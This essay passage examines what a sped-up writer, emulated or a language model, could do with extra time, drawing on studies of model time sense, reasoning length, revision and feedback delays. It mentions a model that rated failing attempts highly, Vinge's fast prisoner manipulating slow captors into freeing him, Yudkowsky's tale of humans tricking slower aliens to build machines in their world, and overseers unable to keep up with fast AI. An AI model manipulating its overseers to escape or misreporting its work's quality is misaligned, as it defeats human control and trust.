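Astra was far better at keeping to a requested time than at predicting how long it would take. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer on the same task, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then began to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes.

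Preliminary experiments from August 2026 show how a model can seem to have a sense of time without having one. The models had to rebuild a program from a version they could run but not read. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its guesses were about four times too long.

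A writer also has to judge how much time has passed while it was not working. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in 76 scenarios where information goes out of date at different rates. The researchers varied the time between messages and asked people whether the model should look the information up again or answer from what it had. Even when the messages carried timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a measure of agreement with people's choices. A novelist with this weakness might return to a chapter after a month and treat its notes on current events as up to date.

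### From a wrong estimate to a different book

A model's mistaken belief about time could change the book it is writing in at least two ways. With 45 minutes left before a deadline, it might skip a chapter revision that would take 20 minutes because it expects the revision to take an hour. Or, after drafting for ten minutes, it might note in its plan that it has been working for hours. That note becomes part of the text it continues from, and because stories about people who have worked for hours often end with them finishing up, the model might hurry the last chapters or stop.

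A model is most likely to write the note about working for hours when it has few time cues. An agent that runs programs collects timestamps as it goes, but a model that writes a novel straight through has only its own prose as context. It is therefore more like the models that answered exam questions and then lost their time cues.

There is good evidence that models write differently when told that time is short. Wang and colleagues gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. With that sentence, answers were on average 5% to 11% shorter, depending on the set of questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier sets, and most models did slightly better on the hardest set. The models may have treated "quickly" as a request for a short answer. The researchers also had models search a grid for a hidden bomb during a countdown, with every token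 of reasoning using up time. Two of the four models reasoned less before each move as the countdown approached zero, while another, which was brief from the start, barely changed. In both experiments the pressure came from outside the model, rather than from its own mistake about the time.

Stopping early can also make the work worse. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's computer tasks, Fable scored 36% when they asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when they asked for an hour. That was unusual. Between the shortest and longest requests, the score rose on only about a quarter of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. Fable's working time followed the request much more closely on open-ended tasks, such as building a large program, where there is always something left to improve. Writing a novel may be more like those tasks.

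None of these studies tests whether a model stops or skips revision because it has misjudged the time. The models that stopped early may have done so because they judged the work finished, and a model that overrates its draft would stop too soon even with a perfect sense of time. In the August experiments, Sol usually stopped after about half an hour, however complex the program was, and it rated several of its attempts in the mid-90s out of 100 when they had scored below 50.

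An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving many copies of a model the same half-revised novel and changing only the clock. Half the copies would see a clock showing that they had been working for 20 minutes, and the other half would see one showing six hours. Neither group would have a deadline. If the six-hour group revised less, the cause would be their belief about how long they had been working.

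Speed would still matter if a model had an accurate clock, because the model may use all the time it has. If Astra worked for the full hour it was asked to on a service that produced tokens 14 times faster, it could take up to 14 times as many steps before it stopped.

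## What more thinking before the same deadline adds

A fast writer can deliver the same text early or keep working on it until the deadline. If the publisher allows a year, the emulation at k = 1000 could write its novel a thousand times from scratch, or write it once and revise it for 999 subjective years. The book would almost certainly be different, but whether it would be better depends on what the writer can do with the extra steps.

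### Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a sped-up mind of human ability "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed, although he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. As an example, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

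A dog lacks the kind of language a novel needs, and a longer life would not give it that language. A human novelist already has the basic abilities and can use the extra years to improve them. She can study other books, or put a chapter away for a decade and come back to it knowing more. She can also take notes to keep track of more than she can remember.

Vinge's own example of weak superhumanity points the same way. He pictures a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he expects, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The prisoner is no cleverer than other people, so the escape comes from the extra time. (Vinge did expect such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.)

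The analogy may still hold for particular faults. A novelist with no ear for dialogue might still write wooden conversations after a thousand years of practice. Nobody knows which faults centuries of practice would fix, since human writers get several decades at most.

A language model's rule f stays the same however long the model works on a book. The model can write notes and reread them, but anything it learns while working has to be in the text it can see. Extra steps therefore help only if the model already has some way of using them.

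### One fast mind or many

Vinge's strong superhumanity resembles what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. Such a mind can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, but it isn't necessarily faster at the work they can do. Bostrom also describes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks each form, including speed superintelligence, could eventually lead to the others. For example, an emulation could use its centuries to redesign its own mind, as Vinge suggested redesigning the dog's.

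According to the same notes, one fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group has to split the task into parts and spend time communicating, and it cannot finish any one part sooner than a single member could. A group might still do better if its members know different things and approach problems differently, though one fast mind could also vary its approach over time. For example, an emulation could spend fifty years writing as a satirist and the next fifty as a tragedian. It would find it harder to read its own book as a stranger would, because it would remember writing it.

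How much it helps to split a token budget across several attempts seems to depend on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run of a language model with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions, where each attempt can start afresh. It helped least on tasks such as programming, where each action changes the files the model works on next. Writing a series whose seventh book depends on the sixth is more like programming.

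A commenter on the reading-group notes doubts that more minds bring more great work. The commenter sees no thousand Mozarts today, though there may be a thousand or more times as many composers as in his time, and thinks this is because a field can pay attention to only so much work. Others replied that in science, earlier generations had already made the easiest discoveries. Limited attention would not stop a writer from improving a single book. But if the easy improvements come first, the 900th year of revision will add much less than the first.

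### Longer reasoning on questions with known answers

Researchers can easily make a language model write out more reasoning before it answers. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without this reasoning. With the reasoning, its score rose from 20.9 to 67.3 on AIME 25, a set of competition maths problems, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench, where another model grades pieces of writing.

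Scientific judgement is less clear-cut than competition maths, but researchers can still mark it if they know the true answer. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked models to measure the thermal properties of a simulated material. Each model could design four experiments and fit the results with a simulator. In the hardest tasks, the simulator lacked some of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, and nobody told the model. For each property, the model had to give a range that it was 95% sure was correct. If it judged its own uncertainty well, about 95% of its ranges would contain the true value.

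| Model and effort | Typical tokens written per task | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,300 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 19,200 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 2,800 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 20,800 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 3,500 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 47,200 | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 70,000 | 38% |

More thinking greatly improved Opus's judgement. It named the missing physics in 35% of runs at default effort and in 92% at extra high effort. Added caution alone does not explain the improvement, because telling Opus to widen its ranges at default effort did not change its results.

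The number of tokens is a poor guide to judgement across models, though. Qwen wrote more than Opus did at extra high effort and was still wrong most of the time. An older Claude model and two open models did not score detectably higher at their highest settings, although two of the three did not think much longer at those settings. Astra did well with a fourteenth of the tokens that Opus needed. Extra time brought out an ability that Opus had but did not help models that apparently lacked it, which is a measurable counterpart to Vinge's question.

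More thinking also has mixed effects on other kinds of judgement. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately as its effort rose to high, but extra high effort did not help further. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a fourfold increase in reasoning left Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on which proofs should pass at 84%, while more effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 72% to 84%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that higher effort generally made two of the models tested less accurate at judging whether parts of a computer task were feasible, because they became too optimistic.

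### When longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer thinking makes models worse. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It would get distracted by the irrelevant numbers, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the numbers. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on standard arithmetic tests.

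The study's most dramatic figure, a fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, needs more caution. The researchers let the model choose how long to think and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones, but a model may think for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers set the thinking budget themselves, R1 showed no such fall.

The same problem affects a finding about inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors that a model makes over many attempts at a question into two parts:

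error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". This share can grow while the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.06 to 0.01 and variance from 0.02 to 0.01, the total error drops from 0.08 to 0.02, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

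Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. This was true even among answers to the same question, where longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a sign that a model may fail unpredictably, but a later deadline would not by itself make a writer erratic.

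More thinking also cannot supply a missing fact. A historical novelist without a library could not work out what bread cost in Lisbon in 1755 by thinking longer, though her guess might become more convincing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that most models did not answer factual questions more accurately when they reasoned longer, and that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers.

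### Longer reasoning in fiction

The most direct test with human readers found little benefit from extra thinking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred GPT-5, which reasons before it writes, to the older GPT-4o in 60.0% of their votes. When GPT-5 used about one and a half times as many reasoning tokens, the figure was 62.9%. But they chose DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, over its closest non-reasoning counterpart 42.9% of the time. All three results are compatible with no real preference.

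The readers also disagreed with one another almost as much as if they had voted at random. The researchers checked for careless voting and concluded that the readers valued different things. With so few readers and stories, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test anything close to a thousandfold increase in thinking.

The researchers had a panel of language models score the same stories, after tuning the panel to agree with human ratings of other stories. The panel favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, whereas the readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes. Most studies of AI writing use model judges, so the gains they report may partly reflect the judges' preferences.

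### Revising the same text again and again

A writer with centuries to spare would probably devote most of them to revision. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times each. With randomness switched off, the first round changed about 6% of the text on average and the last about 0.03%. On average, the model first returned an abstract completely unchanged after 2.6 rounds. From then on, a fully deterministic model would return the same text for a thousand years. (A few abstracts did change again later, presumably because of rounding.)

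With normal randomness, GPT-5.5 kept making small changes, but the amount of change above that background level fell by about 60% per round. A model judge preferred the tenth version to both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts it compared. But the prompt told GPT-5.5 to keep every claim and result, and the researchers had turned its reasoning off. A novelist who can change the plot might take much longer to run out of revisions.

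Studies of longer and freer texts also find that the gains come early. In *Writer-R1* (2026), where models redrafted their work against a list of criteria, most of the improvement came within three rounds. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) found that stories by small models improved over the first few exchanges with an editor model and then levelled off. The editor gave some stories full marks after two or three rounds, so their scores could not rise further. *HLER* (2026) followed 12 economics papers that AI agents wrote and revised. On a ten-point scale, an AI reviewer's scores rose 2.1 points for clarity but only 0.3 for novelty.

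Revision can also damage a text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three recent models rewrote 300 personal narratives and made the narrators' language more uniform, for example in their use of contractions and the first person. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice weakened the effect but did not reverse it. For *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), people rated ten successive rounds of edits by 2024 models. They liked texts less after heavy insertions, even if the insertions were correct.

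Copying errors also add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on long series of editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, the best models had corrupted a quarter of the documents' content on average. A writer that planned to revise for centuries would need to keep its old drafts and compare them with the new ones.

### Knowing which draft is better

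Suppose a writer produces n drafts and keeps the one it likes best. Let σ be the standard deviation of the drafts' quality in the eyes of readers, and let ρ be the correlation between the writer's ratings and the readers'. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the chosen draft will on average beat a typical draft by

gain = ρ × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the average height, in standard deviations, of the best of n random draws. It is 1.54 for ten drafts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

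Even a writer with perfect judgement (ρ = 1) gains only about twice as much from a thousand drafts as from ten. With ρ = 0.3, a writer gains 0.97σ from a thousand drafts, less than a writer with perfect judgement gains from ten, and with ρ = 0 the extra drafts bring no gain.

In mathematics, ρ can be close to 1, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks with a checkable answer, where repeated attempts have a definite target, from open-ended tasks, where success depends on rubrics, preferences or model judges. For fiction, ρ also depends on whose taste counts, because no writer can agree closely with every reader if readers disagree as much as the seven students did.

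Models sometimes produce a good answer and fail to keep it. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit their answers without telling them whether they were right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They kept their correct answers on a software test, where they could run the code. On hard exam questions, repeated attempts added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 when the researchers said whether each answer was correct.

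Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how people and models revise their answers. Both answered once, saw their answer again, and could change it. In one task, they read a film review and guessed the reviewer's score out of ten. People's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models got worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rising from 1.59 to 2.06. The models seemed to drift towards the ratings they gave by default. On multiple-choice maths questions, people improved and the models stayed about the same. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

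Tao and colleagues argue that this happens because a model that sees only its own earlier answer receives no new information about the right one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the people received no new information either. A mathematician rereading a proof may well find a mistake without any outside information. Rereading helps if the writer can notice something it missed the first time.

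Liu and colleagues found that the models they studied often checked their work and backtracked in maths, but mostly planned when writing and hardly ever did either. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a writer finding and fixing faults in its drafts, then rewarded it for doing the same. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, twenty times the gain it had got from thinking alone. Models supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the trained model may partly have learned what model judges score highly.

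Liu and colleagues also point out that repetition, factual mistakes and departures from the brief are fairly definite faults, whereas aesthetic judgements have no right answer. An emulation with a thousand years to write one novel could check every date and remove every contradiction in the plot. It could also write a hundred different endings, but it would still have to choose one, and the extra time might not improve its choice.

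## Writing faster than readers and events can answer

Readers could help the emulation choose among its hundred endings, but they read at human speed. Suppose a reviewer takes 30 days to respond to the first of the ten novels. At k = 1000, the emulation experiences 30,000 subjective days in that time, or about 82 years. It finishes the tenth novel on the reviewer's fourth day, so the review arrives 73 subjective years later.

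Let D be the reviewer's delay in clock time and T the subjective time that the writer needs per novel. While it waits for the first review, the writer can finish

k × D ÷ T

further novels. If D is 30 days and T is a year, a human novelist is one month into the second book when the review arrives. At k = 12, the writer has just finished the second book, and at k = 110 it has just finished the series. At k = 1000, it has had time for 82 more novels.

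The delay matters most when later books depend on an early mistake. Perhaps the writer hints in the first novel that the narrator's brother is dead and thinks the hints are obvious, but most readers miss them. A human novelist would learn this in time to change the second book, but by then the emulation would have written nine sequels that assume readers know about the brother.

Rewriting all nine sequels takes the emulation nine more subjective years, but only 3.3 days pass for everyone else. Readers who spent a little over two hours a day on the series could finish it in 30 days. The emulation could then write the series, wait for their opinions and start again about ten times in one calendar year. It gets much less feedback per page than a human novelist, but it can get more feedback per calendar year on the series as a whole. It loses that advantage if the publisher releases each novel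 as soon as it is finished.

### Amdahl's law

Waiting also limits how much sooner a fast writer can deliver. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the general argument about machines with many processors. About 40% of a computer's instructions were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which apparently had to be done one step at a time. Designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Adding processors could therefore raise a machine's output at most five to seven times.

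Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but the argument now usually appears as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster, k is how many times faster it gets, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a novelist spends 90% of each year writing and thinking, and the other 36.5 days waiting for readers. At k = 1000, the writing shrinks to less than eight hours but the waiting still takes 36.5 days. S is then 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

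| k | Overall speed-up | Clock time for ten novels | Subjective wait per novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 months | 36.5 days |
| 10 | 5.3 | 22.8 months | 1 year |
| 100 | 9.2 | 13.1 months | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 12.1 months | 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 12.0 months | 100,000 years |

Raising k from 100 to 1000 brings the series forward by one month and adds 90 subjective years of waiting per novel.

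Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a faster machine to do the same job. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three scientific programs that spent 0.4% to 0.8% of their running time on serial work, which must be done one step at a time. By Amdahl's reasoning, 1,024 processors should have made them roughly 110 to 200 times faster. The group measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times because it had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. Scientists with more computing power choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the serial work hardly grows.

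An emulated novelist that keeps the one-year deadline can do the same. The 328.5 days not spent waiting give it 900 subjective years of writing, a thousand times what a human novelist gets from the same days, but it hears from readers only as often as the human does. Gustafson's reply therefore helps most when the extra work needs no extra input from outside. That is true of a finer grid but less true of a novel, if the early levelling-off in the revision studies is any guide.

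### A year in a sealed room

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern asks what people could do with a room from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside the room for every day outside, so k is 365. He finds surprisingly few uses for it.

People who stay in the chamber for a year need food, and growing it indoors takes powered lamps, perhaps run by a miniature nuclear reactor. Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, kept many highly skilled people busy full time with maintenance alone, so the chamber's occupants might spend most of their extra year farming.

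A researcher with enough food would still lack materials. She could hardly bring a whole library or laboratory, and many supplies are too expensive or perishable to buy just in case. Cut off from colleagues, she might spend months on an approach that doesn't work, and members of a small group might convince each other of the same error. If she left the room for an hour to look something up, she would lose 15 days of time inside.

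Gwern thinks an emulation would fare much better, because most of these problems come from shutting a human body in a room. An emulation needs electricity instead of crops. It can keep a large library as files, exchange messages while it works, and stop running when it has nothing useful to do.

Even so, an emulation has to wait a long time for anything that isn't in its files. At k = 1000, a web page that loads in half a second takes more than eight subjective minutes. If an emulation writing a historical novel needs a parish register that nobody has digitized, and an archivist takes a day to find and photograph it, the emulation waits 2.7 subjective years.

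### Sped-up senses

The biologist PZ Myers doubted that anyone could emulate a brain at all. In *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he drew on his work with zebrafish brains, which are only a few hundred microns long, and dismissed the idea of slicing and scanning a human one. He also objected to running an emulation faster, arguing that changing the time scale would spoil the inputs from outside the simulation, and that a human brain without any inputs would go insane.

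Inputs are a real problem at high speed. At a speedup of k = 1000, a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would reach an emulated ear as one vibration every five seconds, far too low to hear. A three-second sentence would seem to last 50 minutes.

But programmers can simulate the emulation's body and surroundings at the same speed as its brain, and the paper Myers criticized has sections on both. In a virtual room that also runs at k = 1000, voices, footsteps and daylight would seem normal. Someone outside could record a sentence and send it in, and the emulation would hear it at the usual pitch. The emulation could also have a small robot body. Hanson calculates that a kilo-em could naturally control one about a millimetre tall, because smaller limbs swing faster.

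Simulated surroundings resolve the worry about insanity, at least as far as it concerns the senses, but they don't replace news from outside, because they contain only what programmers put into them and what follows from it. An emulation could walk around a virtual town for 82 years without learning whether readers had noticed that the brother was dead.

### How much a mind can infer from little data

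A writer with 82 years to study a single review might learn more from it than a human would. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates how far such study could go. It is set on an Earth where potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as on ours. Stars begin to change brightness, one per second, and stop after about six weeks, having transmitted four million bits. Ten years later a second message arrives, and others follow.

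Scientists work out that each message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they gradually infer the physics of that space. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens whose computer runs our universe. People eventually persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, trick someone there into mixing the right chemicals, and build machines in the alien world. All this takes three alien days and half a billion Earth years, so k is about 60 billion.

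According to the story, the theoretical limit on learning from data is far higher than people assume. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a written review contains thousands of bits. But those bits help only if they relate to what the writer wants to know. A review that discusses only the prose, for example, reveals little about whether the plot makes sense.

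Even in the story, thought alone does not settle the main question. After years of work by the whole planet, the humans still cannot tell whether the first picture shows a five-dimensional space or encodes the starting state of a kind of computer program. The first 128 bits of the second picture decide between these two theories, and the third picture forces a major change to the winning one. The humans later learn a great deal from the aliens' own experiments.

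An emulated novelist could use a review in a similar way. If the reviewer complains that the middle of the book drags, the emulation might think of twenty causes, including some that a busy human novelist would miss. It could write a version to address each one, but it would need another reader to tell it which version had solved the problem.

Kelly argues in *Thinkism* (2008) that intelligence alone cannot solve problems. Finding out how cells age requires experiments on cells, and their metabolism does not speed up when scientists think faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Scientists can simulate a cell quickly, but they have to test the simulation against real cells at the cells' own pace.

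One of Kelly's readers replied that experimenting on a model is a form of thinking when the model contains enough of the world, but conceded that a model won't cover everything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI systems that work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which could do between ten months and eight years of human-speed work during a 30-day review. He expects limits such as slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the unpredictability of complex systems to hold them back. But he thinks AI will eventually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable.

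These arguments apply to different parts of a novelist's work. An emulation can learn a lot about structure and style from existing novels and reviews, and at k = 1000 it has time to read them. Kelly's argument applies to changes in taste and to reactions to the emulation's own new book, which do not exist until somebody reads it. A book's popularity may be hard to predict even with good data, since readers influence one another.

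### Speed relative to the world

Some philosophers treat speed as part of intelligence. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. They have the same abilities in the sense that they compute the same function, but only the fast machine can steer a body through the world, and Dennett would be willing to say that only the fast machine has a mind.

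Dennett argues that a mind's speed matters relative to the speed of events. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold without losing anything. His examples all concern minds that are too slow, such as missile-defence software that would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. A human novelist is already fast enough to respond to reviews that take a month, so on this view extra speed would not make her more intelligent at that task. Extra speed would help with a newspaper column about something that happened an hour before the deadline, because an emulation at k = 1000 would have 42 subjective days to write it.

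In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Suber (1989) distinguishes the speed at which the parts of a mind exchange information from the speed at which the world changes. He observes that people would miss the point of a book if they read one word a year, and would not enjoy building a tower at one block a month. He adds that this may be true only of human brains. But an emulation is a copy of a human brain, so it would probably have the same trouble. If a human spoke at 150 words a minute to an emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, it would hear one word every seven subjective minutes.

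Hanson expects slow emulations to do fewer tasks better and fast ones to coordinate more tasks. An emulation has a limited number of useful subjective years. A fast one can spend them on many related tasks over a short period, while a slow one can spend them on a few tasks over a long period, with more clock time to improve at those tasks and adapt as the job changes.

Another reason to expect slow emulations to do better is that they can get more feedback during a career. A career of two subjective centuries lasts 73 clock days at k = 1000, long enough for two consecutive 30-day reviews. At k = 10, there is time for more than 240.

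Fast emulations have the advantage when the parts of a project depend on one another. *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests having one very fast emulation write every part of a large software project. The parts of a ten-novel series also depend on one another, and a single author does not have to explain the plot to nine others.

### Learning to judge from outcomes

A writer is well calibrated about its readers if what it considers 70% likely happens about 70% of the time. Suppose it predicts, for many different chapters, whether most test readers will want to read on. After n independent outcomes, the typical error in measuring its success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n), which is 14 percentage points for ten outcomes and about five for a hundred. A faster writer can make more predictions per day, but its readers don't respond any sooner.

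If each outcome takes 30 days and the writer learns from each before making the next prediction, a hundred outcomes take 8.2 clock years, or 8,200 subjective years at k = 1000. Sending a hundred chapters to different readers at once gives a hundred outcomes in a month. The writer can find out how good its judgement was, but it cannot use the first outcome to improve the second prediction. Amodei makes a similar point about science, where many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last.

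Feedback could help a writer more than extra drafts. Learning what readers like raises ρ, the correlation between the writer's ratings and readers' ratings in the earlier formula for choosing among drafts. If feedback raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.6, the writer would gain almost as much from ten drafts as it previously gained from a thousand.

Thinking can still improve calibration when the writer has something to check its ideas against. The language models that gave more reliable ranges after longer reasoning had experimental data and a simulator. In *That Alien Message*, groups of students see only the first 32 rows of a picture, form a theory, and test it on the next 224. An emulated novelist with a hundred reviews could likewise read twenty, predict the other eighty, and discover its mistakes the same day.

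### Pausing and switching tasks

The simplest remedy is to pause the emulation after each novel until the reviews arrive. With nine pauses of 30 days, the series takes about 274 days in total, which is still 13 times faster than a human. The emulation doesn't experience the pauses, and it starts the tenth novel with reviews of the first nine. Only a publisher who needs the series within days would have a strong reason to object.

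Running slowly is a less complete version of the same remedy. Overcoming Bias predicts that emulations that often talk to humans will run at close to human speed. A slower emulation can move to faster hardware to talk with a faster one, but a human reader can't, so the writer has to slow down.

The emulation could instead work on something else while it waits. That is practical at k = 12, when one unrelated novel fills the 30 days. At k = 1000, the emulation would need 82 unrelated novels to fill them, and by the end it might have forgotten much of the first one. Switching also would not fix faults that recur across books. A writer whose hints are too subtle would probably make them too subtle in all 82.

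### Simulated readers

Fast readers would shorten the delay. An emulated reader at k = 1000 could deliver a 30-day review in 43 minutes, so the writer would wait the usual 30 subjective days. Someone could save a copy of the reader before it saw the first draft and use that copy for the second, so that it read every draft as a newcomer, which no human can do. Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies of themselves for such tasks, but copies of the writer might share its blind spots.

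Emulated readers would be expensive, however. Hanson thinks intelligent background characters in virtual worlds would usually cost too much to run. Emulated readers would also have the tastes their originals had when they were scanned, and a saved copy would not keep up with changes in the outside world.

Language models are much cheaper than human readers, but they can be poor substitutes for them. In the short-story experiment described earlier, a panel of models almost always preferred the reasoning model's stories, while human readers were nearly evenly split, even though the researchers had tuned the panel to agree with people about other stories. Kelly's argument implies that even when a simulated reader has agreed with real ones on earlier work, someone has to check it against them on the new work.

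A fast writer would make the problem worse by relying heavily on its panel. If the panel's scores correlate at 0.3 with readers' opinions and the writer picks the panel's favourite from a thousand drafts, the panel would rate that draft 3.2 standard deviations above average, but readers would rate it only about one. The gap widens as the writer tries more drafts.

Simulated readers are probably most useful for narrow questions, such as whether two chapters contradict each other. Asking them whether the hints about the brother are clear enough is riskier, because a model that takes in every sentence might notice hints that a tired person reading on a train would miss.

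### Human editors

Human editors would soon fall behind a writer that never paused. If an editor needs 30 days per novel, an emulation at k = 1000 finishes 82 novels in that time, so keeping up takes 82 editors. Even then, each editor's comments would arrive 82 subjective years after the emulation had finished the book.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already putting pressure on people who oversee work, though none of it concerns fiction. MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* reports that AI is doubling bosses' workloads. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Managers Are Struggling to Keep Up with the AI Productivity Boom* cites a survey by Atlassian, which sells coordination software, in which 87% of knowledge workers said their teams lacked the time or capacity to coordinate. The survey did not ask about checking finished work. The article advises managers to act less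 like an editor-in-chief and concentrate on the team's direction.

For a novelist's editor, that could mean reading the outline first. If the outline takes an hour to read, an emulation at k = 1000 waits only 42 subjective days even if it keeps running, compared with 82 years for a review of the finished book. A commenter on *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a forum post about how slow human trials are, suggests a similar approach in medicine, running huge numbers of tiny experiments on chips and getting quick results from worms.

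Small tests miss some faults. An editor could tell from an outline that the sequels depend on the brother's death, but not whether readers will pick up the hints. To find out, the emulation could send a few people the three chapters that contain the hints and pause for an evening while they read.

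## What a long series does to its writer and its text

An emulation takes ten subjective years to write ten novels at any speed, even if it is paused while it waits for readers. That is long enough for a novelist to tire of her characters or forget what she decided about them in the first book. A series also gets harder to keep consistent as it grows, whoever writes it. A fast writer meets these problems sooner, within four days for an emulation at k = 1000 and within half an hour for a language model that writes ten novels straight through.

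### Burnout and age

Vinge guessed that a mind of human ability running at high speed "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", but he did not say why. He was writing about the prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. Later in the essay, when discussing immortality, he suggests a much shorter limit that applies at any speed. After a few thousand years, he thinks, a mind that never gained capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person.

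An exact loop is very unlikely. Under the rule s(n+1) = f(s(n), x(n), r(n)), a mind that receives no input and no random numbers repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. But even 1,000 on/off switches have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and an emulation that takes a step every tenth of a simulated millisecond takes only about 10¹⁵ steps in 3,000 years. Vinge presumably meant that such a mind would run out of new thoughts. Ten years of writing is far too short for that, but ten thousand years might be long enough, and the series would take that long if the publisher waited ten years and the emulation wrote the whole time.

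Hanson expects minds to decline much sooner. He argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. Within a few subjective centuries, he thinks, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At k = 1000, three subjective centuries pass in 110 days, so a publisher that kept one instance writing without a break would have to replace it about three times a year.

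An emulated novelist should be able to write the ten novels before its abilities decline with age. Hanson puts the age of peak productivity at 50 or more, and an emulation of a forty-year-old would turn fifty as it finished the series. The risk of decline would be greater if it kept running until the first review arrived, 82 years later, or if it spent 999 years revising a single book.

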